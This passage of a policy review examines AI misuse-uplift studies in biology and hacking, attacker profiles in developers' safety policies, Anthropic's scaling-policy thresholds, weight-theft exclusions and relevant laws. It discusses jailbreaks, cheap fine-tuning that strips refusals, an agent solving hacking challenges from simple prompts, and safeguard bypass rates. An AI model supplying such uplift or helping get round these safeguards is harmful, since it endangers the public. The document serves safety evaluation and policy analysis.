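To count as material uplift, a difference had to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, cover at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appear in both new and revised plans. With 20 comparisons, for example, Amazon's correction lowers the usual significance level from 5% to 0.25%. Such a strict rule reduces false alarms, but it also makes a real danger easier to miss, which is often the worse mistake in a safety test.

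### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help novices do physical laboratory work. This is the 153-participant trial that CSIS cites. It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

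Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

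Hong and colleagues gave 77 people access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 participants had only the internet. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory and free materials, so the trial represents a novice who has already obtained them.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
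| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The groups differed by one person on the main outcome. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

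Other results show signs of a modest benefit. People with models completed the cell-growing task about six days earlier, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The difference in cell-growing success was statistically significant only among people who attended regularly. That comparison is less reliable because it excludes dropouts, so the groups are no longer fully random.

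Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because few people had finished the tasks, so it's weaker evidence than a main outcome chosen in advance.

An attacker has to complete every task, so gains on each one could multiply. Three independent gains of 1.42 would make overall success 1.42^3 = 2.9 times as likely. But the same statistical model estimated only 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35.

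### Written and coding tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), from Scale AI, SecureBio and other institutions, found a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. (This is Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, not the James Zhang who proposed the attacker taxonomy.) The researchers gave 57 novices questions and coding problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Participants could use several models at once and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

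Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

On most tests with available data, the best model alone did better than novices using models. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 0.49, while novices with models scored 0.25. Many participants could have done better by copying a good model's answers. Evaluators should also test the model alone, because a real attacker might simply follow its advice.

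On one set of tasks, participants with models scored no better than those without them, averaging 0.53 and 0.58 respectively. Both groups received the scientific paper that the tasks were based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the advantage of having a model, although a missing instruction and some refusals also affected the results. If they are right, the uplift on such a task depends on whether the attacker would have found the paper anyway.

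They also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that safeguards barely reduce misuse. This is weak evidence for that conclusion because participants may not have mentioned every refusal, and a model may answer a test question about a dangerous subject but refuse an openly harmful request.

### Why the two results are compatible

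The two trials tested different abilities. A person can get a written question right by copying a correct answer, but laboratory work also takes practical skill. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

The internet group in the laboratory also had eight weeks to find instructions. Suppose that by the end, 80% of people without a model have sound instructions and 95% of people with one do, but only 8% of people with sound instructions can carry them out. The chances of success are then

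0.80 × 0.08 = 6.4% without the model, and

0.95 × 0.08 = 7.6% with it.

These numbers are invented, but they show how a model can supply useful knowledge and still make little difference to the final result.

The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't easily recognise. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. Some participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% never uploaded an image to a model.

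Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the written study's ratio of 3.5 is above the laboratory study's range for a typical task. The finding that CSIS cites, 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, fits the same pattern. A developer that ran only the written test might overestimate the risk from novices, while one that ran only the laboratory test might overlook the risk from people who already have the practical skills.

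### A hacking trial and its successor

In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found little uplift from AI in hacking, even though hacking requires no laboratory skills. RAND ran the trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers gave AI tools to half of 157 participants with different levels of skill, then asked all of them to complete three simulated attacks.

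On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. The uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI, so those results can't show much about differences between the groups. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, so the trial measured what people could do with the safeguards on.

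Four weeks after RAND published that trial, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) reported a test of newer models on the same challenges. The researchers gave the agent Claude Code simple prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. A person only had to step in when a process got stuck.

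The researchers ran the agent themselves instead of recruiting novices, so this wasn't an uplift trial. But people without AI almost always failed the harder challenges in the earlier trial, so if a novice can install and start the agent, the uplift on those challenges is close to the maximum. The result may not carry over to a well-defended company, because the targets had no active defenders.

The human trial tested chatbots that gave advice, while the later test used an agent that did the work. Evaluators can't afford to repeat a trial with 157 people for every new model, but they can run the model alone on the same tasks for a few dollars. If the new model completes tasks that people using the previous model failed, the trial's null result no longer supports a release decision.

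### Trained scientists and expert red teams

The laboratory trial provides little evidence about trained scientists. Suppose a scientist working on an unfamiliar problem has a 50% chance of finding sound instructions without a model and an 80% chance with one, and can carry out sound instructions 70% of the time. The model then raises the chance of success from 35% to 56%, a gain of 21 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the novice in the earlier example. A scientist can also ask more precise questions than a novice and is more likely to notice a wrong answer.

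Experts don't always gain more, though. In RAND's hacking trial, the estimated gain was smaller for people with technical backgrounds, perhaps because they already knew some of the information the models could provide. Evaluators need to test skilled people separately to find out which effect is larger.

Amazon deliberately excluded skilled people from its trial. Gupta and colleagues argue that such people can already plan or carry out an attack without a model, and that company policies mostly concern people who gain that ability from a model. But a trial could test the first claim. The radicalised microbiologist in James Zhang's taxonomy would have had too much training to take part, but might lack exactly the knowledge a model could supply.

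Evaluators often use expert red teams to represent skilled attackers. A single success is enough to show that a skilled person can get dangerous help from a model. But if a virologist writes a workable plan with a model, the evaluator doesn't know whether the virologist could have written it alone. Paskov and colleagues note that red-teaming often lacks the controlled comparison needed to answer this.

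Evaluators can add the comparison by randomly assigning experts to work with or without the model. Gupta and colleagues list two early attempts. In one, RAND assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. In the other, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students in 2024 and found at most a mild benefit, which wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both results concern models that are now very old.

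Expert red teams can also help evaluate misuse by novices. Experts may find useful answers that novices wouldn't know to ask for, so the red team's results give a cautious estimate of what a model could tell a novice who later improves at using it. The evaluator would still need a trial with novices to learn whether they could act on the answers.

### How much a small trial can rule out

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. The actual rates were far lower, which made any difference between the groups much harder to detect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

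A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference with a one-sided 5% test:

*n* ≈ 6.2 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

With *p*₁ = 6.6% and *p*₂ = 12.3%, *n* is a little over 300. That is about four times as many people as the trial had, and each would need eight weeks in a laboratory.

A trial in which nobody succeeds can't rule out danger. If none of ten participants succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. If none of 77 succeeds, it could be as high as 3.8%, or about 38 successes if 1,000 similar people tried. An average also gives little information about the few unusually able or persistent people who may account for most of the risk.

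Developers have nevertheless relied on very small trials. Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 Anthropic trial with 8 to 10 people per group, in which Claude Opus 4 improved results by a factor of 2.53 and Claude Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.70. With so few people, one exceptional participant can change the ratio considerably. According to Zhang and colleagues, evidence of this kind contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4. Uncertain evidence is a better reason to add safeguards than to remove them, because an unnecessary safeguard usually does less harm than a missed danger.

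*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot trial, argues that researchers should describe in detail how AI changes people's work instead of trying to prove statistically whether uplift occurred. One of its reasons is that nobody needs a single yes-or-no answer. Such descriptions can show which step a model helps with, as the step-by-step results from Hong and colleagues do. But a developer does need a yes-or-no answer when deciding whether to release a model, and Amazon used its trial for that purpose.

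According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the computer scientist David Krueger told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A trial can still support a limited claim if the evaluator decides beforehand how much uplift would be unacceptable. If the limit is a doubling of the success rate, the top of the estimated range has to be below 2. The laboratory trial found no significant effect on the main outcome, but it would fail that test because its range for a typical task extends to 2.62.

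Such a claim covers only the people and conditions in the trial. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice test or planned an attack. Developers should report those details, along with participants' subject knowledge and experience with AI, the money and equipment available to them, the tools the comparison group could use, and the exact model versions. A model may change during a months-long trial, and people may get better at using it after release. Paskov and colleagues therefore distinguish what people can do with a model today from what they could do after a few years of practice.

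## Which attackers company policies and laws cover

Many developers publish capability thresholds in safety policies, some of which also describe the attacker. For *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang collected every description of an attacker in twelve developers' policies as of 21 April 2026. The table summarises most of these descriptions.

| Developer and date of policy | Attacker for CBRN weapons | Attacker for hacking |
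|---|---|---|
| Magic, 2024 | A malicious non-expert, or an expert | A talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of compute |
| Amazon, 2025 | Someone who isn't an expert in the subject | A moderately skilled person, such as one with an undergraduate's grasp of hacking |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A medium-skilled person with a science or technical education; an expert with a related PhD | From "low-skilled" to "well-resourced and expert" |
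| OpenAI, 2025 | A novice with a basic relevant technical background; an expert; terrorists | "Unilateral actors"; professional hackers |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" |
| G42, 2025 | A person with only introductory biology experience | "Even a determined actor" |
| Meta, 2026 | Small cells with low or moderate skill; well-resourced groups with high skill | None; Meta refers instead to work that takes expert teams a month or more |
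| Anthropic, 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds; expert-backed teams | None |
| Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia, 2024–2025 | None | None |

Magic's hacking profile is the most specific. At the $4.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $1 million pays for

$1,000,000 ÷ $4.50 = 222,000 chip-hours,

or about 100 chips running day and night for three months. At $3 per million tokens, it buys 333 billion tokens, enough for about 3,300 attacks as long as those in AISI's network exercise. An outsider could compare these figures with a published test and see whether Magic had tried hard enough. The profile still leaves out how the student gets the model, whether anyone helps, and how much money is available for anything besides compute.

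A test against a "well-resourced" attacker is much harder to check. Zhang asks whether five or a hundred attempts better represents how many such an attacker could make, and none of the labels specifies a number.

Education is easier to check than resources, at least when a developer describes its participants. For example, Amazon's policy refers to someone who isn't a subject expert, which roughly matches the people in its uplift trial.

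The survey covers few open-weight developers, for whom a bad guess about attackers would be hardest to correct. Zhang notes that major ones, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not published descriptions of the attackers they consider.

### How hard evaluators promise to try

Some developers also describe how much elicitation their evaluators should do. OpenAI aims to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", adjusted for the access those actors are likely to have. Microsoft wants evaluators to extrapolate from the resources used in the test to those attackers have. Meta wants to model competent, motivated attackers and to consider their money and access to compute, restricted materials and laboratories.

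OpenAI's wording is the most demanding, because it rules out testing against the typical attacker. Suppose 1,000 people might misuse a model, of whom 900 can spend $1,000, 90 can spend $50,000 and 10 can spend $1 million. An evaluator could call any of these budgets realistic. The high end rules out $1,000 but could still mean $50,000, which covers 99% of the group, or $1 million, which covers everyone.

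That choice could change the result. The strong model in the earlier example passed at $1,000 and failed at $1 million. In its gpt-oss study, OpenAI assumed a computing budget in the millions, which shows how it interpreted its standard in that case. An outsider couldn't have predicted that figure from the policy wording alone.

### Anthropic's changing assumptions about effort

Anthropic has rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy several times since 2023, and the attackers it covers have changed. The first version (Anthropic, 2023) introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of protections that become stricter as models become more dangerous. A model would need the third level, ASL-3, if access to the model substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe. Anthropic would count what the model could do immediately and what it could do after fine-tuning, better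 prompts, tools and other work that cost less than 1% as much as its training.

Anthropic expected that an attacker could almost certainly remove trained refusals within the 1% limit, so it ignored refusals when deciding whether a model was dangerous. It also explicitly accounted for a thief fine-tuning a stolen copy.

The percentage implies a fairly rich attacker. For GPT-4, with an estimated training cost of $78 million, the limit would be

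0.01 × $78 million = $780,000.

For Gemini Ultra it would be nearly $2 million. Both sums are far more than the cost of the fine-tuning attacks on small models described earlier. But the limit depends on the developer's spending, so a model that costs $1 billion to train would imply an attacker with $10 million, even if terrorist groups had no more money than before.

Anthropic's 2023 policy also called for a safety buffer of six times the "effective compute", a measure that combines computation with improvements in training methods, so that tests would raise an alarm well before a model became dangerous. World-class experts testing the safeguards of an ASL-3 model were expected to spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each subject.

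Anthropic had trouble following its policy in the first year, according to its own review, which is included on a page that records changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought this probably hadn't made the models look much less capable than they were. In one area, it hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it couldn't confidently predict a buffer with its methods.

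In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the 1% limit and the buffer with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential attackers. Attackers' expected effort is the right quantity to consider, but the new rule is harder to check because it depends on Anthropic's own estimate. Someone who knew the training cost could calculate the old 1% limit.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires evaluators to assume that jailbreaks and theft are possible, so they test models without the safety training that could hide their abilities. They also consider what a realistic attacker could gain from fine-tuning, expert prompting and added software. At a minimum, they fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

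The policy also accounts for methods that improve after the test. Anthropic considers techniques that a "moderately resourced group" could use without building large amounts of custom infrastructure or obtaining confidential information. It leaves some margin in case someone steals the model or modifies it through Anthropic's fine-tuning service in the following months. Anthropic doesn't say how large the margin is and acknowledges that such effects are very hard to estimate.

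Version 2.2 calls for testing safeguards with red-teaming that represents attackers with realistic access and resources. It doesn't specify a number of hours or a passing score. Anthropic explains that the right score depends on other factors, including how quickly it can respond to a jailbreak. It also warns that a model with public weights might never pass, because fine-tuning can probably remove the safeguards easily.

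### The thieves that ASL-3 security leaves out

ASL-3 includes a separate standard for preventing theft of the weights. Anthropic lists the attackers it covers:

- hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups
- terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
- Anthropic's own employees, with exceptions
- state programmes that use broad techniques without targeting a particular company.

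The standard excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. It also excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop new attacks using unknown software flaws. Anthropic reasons that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't make these groups much more dangerous. Google DeepMind makes a related argument about who benefits from a stolen model. Both arguments are weaker if the thief passes the weights on.

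Version 2.2 excludes "sophisticated" insiders, a broader group than the word implies because Anthropic defines sophistication by access instead of skill. Anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access, counts as sophisticated. The standard therefore excludes the employees who could copy the weights most easily.

Anthropic explained this in the policy's change log. It was concerned about many people with little training using a model without safeguards. It expected them to get such a model more often through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and it thought the few employees who might steal the weights didn't significantly change the risk.

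This leaves out the people who would receive the model if one of those employees leaked it. Jailbreaks may be more likely than leaks, but leaks could still account for much of the harm.

People also dispute what Anthropic promised about corporate espionage. The 2023 policy covered industrial espionage, and Version 2.2 lists corporate espionage teams without qualification. Critics can reasonably read this as covering a rival company's spies wherever Anthropic's models run. If a cloud company that hosts the weights also competes with Anthropic, the espionage team could be the host's own staff, some of whom may have privileged access to the machines.

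The reply is that such a person would be a sophisticated insider, whom the standard excludes, and that a few very large companies might fall under the exclusion for groups with state-level resources. The text partly supports each side. Anthropic has to document how models in a partner's environment meet the standard, which favours the critics. But its definition of a sophisticated insider depends on access to the systems and doesn't specify who must employ the insider.

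Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy clearly covers a hired team that breaks in from outside with known methods. The policy is unclear about whether it also covers an engineer with privileged access at a cloud company. To test whether Anthropic had kept its promise, an evaluator would first need to list that engineer as a separate attacker, with a stated employer, level of access and budget.

### Two weapons thresholds with different attackers

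Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has separate thresholds for non-novel (CB-1) and novel (CB-2) chemical and biological weapons.

| | CB-1: non-novel weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities |
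| What the model has to do | Significantly help them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Scale of harm | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| What Anthropic plans to do | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve them | Extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on specific threats |
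| What it recommends for the industry | Stop individuals and small teams from gaining much through the product or through theft | Stop even well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |

A model can cross one threshold without crossing the other, because the two attackers lack different things.

To test for CB-2, Anthropic asks whether a team could use the model to do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit a rare specialist. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so it excludes newer models from other companies. An evaluator could compare three groups of similar teams: one with a 2023 model, one with a 2023 model and a specialist, and one with the new model.

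Suppose the group with a specialist's help succeeds 40% of the time on a harmless substitute task, the group with the new model 25%, and the group with neither 10%. The model provides substantial uplift, since it raises success by 15 percentage points. But a specialist raises it by 30, so the model hasn't replaced the specialist. Few evaluators could recruit enough world-leading specialists to run such a trial, so experts would probably have to judge pieces of the work separately.

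The wording of this threshold changed several times as models approached it. In 2025, the equivalent threshold covered substantial uplift to "moderately resourced state programs". Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help such programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that a clear answer might soon be "difficult or impossible".

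By April, the policy gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example of the attacker, according to Zhang. Anthropic revised the threshold again in May, saying the new version better matched the threat it was concerned about. It also discussed the change in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

The current definition describes the attacker more clearly, with an approximate budget, a level of education and a dated baseline. It also seems to require a more capable model, since replacing a specialist is harder than providing substantial uplift. Developers have an incentive to choose assumptions that help their models pass, so such changes deserve scrutiny. A developer that changes its threshold could remove much of the doubt by reporting its current models' results under both the old and new definitions.

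Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, although an attacker, GTG-1002, used Claude for hacking in 2025. That year, Anthropic had listed hacking as an area it would keep assessing, but didn't set a threshold or specify an attacker.

### What an outsider can check at Anthropic

Anthropic plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with its threat models, test results, safeguards and reasoning. Outsiders can use these reports to check which attacker the company considered. To check whether a test matched that attacker, they would also need details such as the time limit and the amount spent on elicitation, which Anthropic's policy doesn't explicitly require the reports to include.

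Outside experts have more access only in some circumstances. Anthropic has to commission an external review if a report covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers at the company, can request a review in other cases. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. About once a year, another outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

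The condition about automated research may soon apply. In November 2026, thezvi's *AI #193* quoted Anthropic's stock-market filing, which warned that the company might "imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. At that level, Anthropic recommends that developers protect against users backed by leading states and against their own most privileged employees. If other developers don't follow its industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic commits to following them only in limited circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

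Company reports can reveal attackers whom a policy overlooks. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a disclosure in the August Risk Report that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. CB-1 concerns people who reach the model through its products or steal it. A contractor with a science degree fits its description of the attacker but may have a different kind of access. An accurate test of the public product could still have missed this route.

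The disclosure shows that outsiders depend heavily on Anthropic to report its own gaps, although it doesn't show that any contractor misused the model. Version 3.4 requires the company to discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, which at least gives readers a basis for asking about them.

Anthropic also tests its safeguards with substitutes for more capable attackers. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for reporting them. It declared the goal met in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September.

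This benchmark is more concrete than a promise to match "realistic" attackers, because outsiders know roughly whom the system had to beat. But Anthropic assessed the result itself, and the bounties covered only filters for biological weapons. Hundreds of people looking for rewards may not be equivalent to a state team that works full-time and keeps its discoveries secret. Anthropic hopes the method will help it stay ahead of such teams, but beating the bounty participants doesn't show that it can.

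### What laws and official guidance require

Laws have so far dealt mostly with transparency. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but developers still choose which attackers the framework covers. Anthropic has a separate compliance document for such laws, and Zhang found that it repeats the description of people with basic technical backgrounds from Anthropic's voluntary policy. That wording can therefore gain some legal force, although it is vague and so hard to enforce.

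The European Union's AI Act, which is also binding, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to protect them against theft. The Act doesn't specify the skill or budget of the attackers developers must consider. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more detailed but voluntary. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, or they can show compliance in another way.

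Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to match what realistic attackers could achieve. An evaluator can meet both requirements by using the best elicitation method first, then estimating how much of the result a realistic attacker could reproduce.

Under the Code, each signatory also commits to setting a security goal that specifies which attackers its protections should stop, including outside groups and insiders. The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable open-weight model already exists, since an attacker would gain little by stealing the weaker one. As open-weight models improve, more closed models could qualify for the exemption.

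The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance called AI 800-1. In the second public draft, from January 2025, NIST encourages developers to describe potential attackers and how they might misuse a model, then use those descriptions to assess the risk. The draft doesn't set a standard budget for an attacker.

| Text | Legal force | Who specifies the attacker | Who could check that a test matched |
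|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding | The developer | The public can read the framework, but may not see enough detail about the tests |
| EU AI Act | Binding | The Act leaves this open | The regulator can request information and evaluate a model itself |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The developer, within broad categories | The regulator receives a detailed report; the public may get only a summary |
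| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | Voluntary | The developer | Outsiders can use whatever the developer chooses to publish |

The EU regulator is in the best position to check whether an evaluator spent enough, because it can see information that a developer wouldn't want to publish. But it can't tell if the developer describes the attacker only as "moderately resourced".

### Legal limits on fine-tuning

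Some lawmakers have used the amount of computation to decide who is responsible for a modified model. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of one of the largest models as a new model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer would have kept much of the responsibility, so it would have had to consider what others could do to its model fairly cheaply.

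Under the European Commission's guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act, which is binding, but they aren't binding themselves.

The table compares the two legal limits with the 1% that Anthropic used in 2023 for a hypothetical model that took 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, assuming the cost of fine-tuning is proportional to computation.

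| Limit | Operations | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | 10^24 | $1 million |
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10^25 | $30 million |
| EU guidelines | 3.3 × 10^25 | $33 million |

Anthropic's figure limited the attacker's effort, while the legal figures divide responsibility between companies. An evaluator shouldn't use a legal limit as an attacker's budget without evidence that attackers have that much money, and shouldn't ignore modifications below the limit. The fine-tuning attack on filtered models described earlier cost roughly $150, far below either legal limit.

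A regulator could check these limits more easily than a phrase such as "realistic attacker" if it knew how much computation was used to train the original model. Developers often keep that figure secret. If a company modifying a model in the Act's highest-risk category can't find or estimate the figure, the limit under the EU guidelines is instead a third of 10^25 operations. In the example, that lowers the limit from $33 million to about $3.3 million, so a company's legal status could depend on what it knows about the original model's training.
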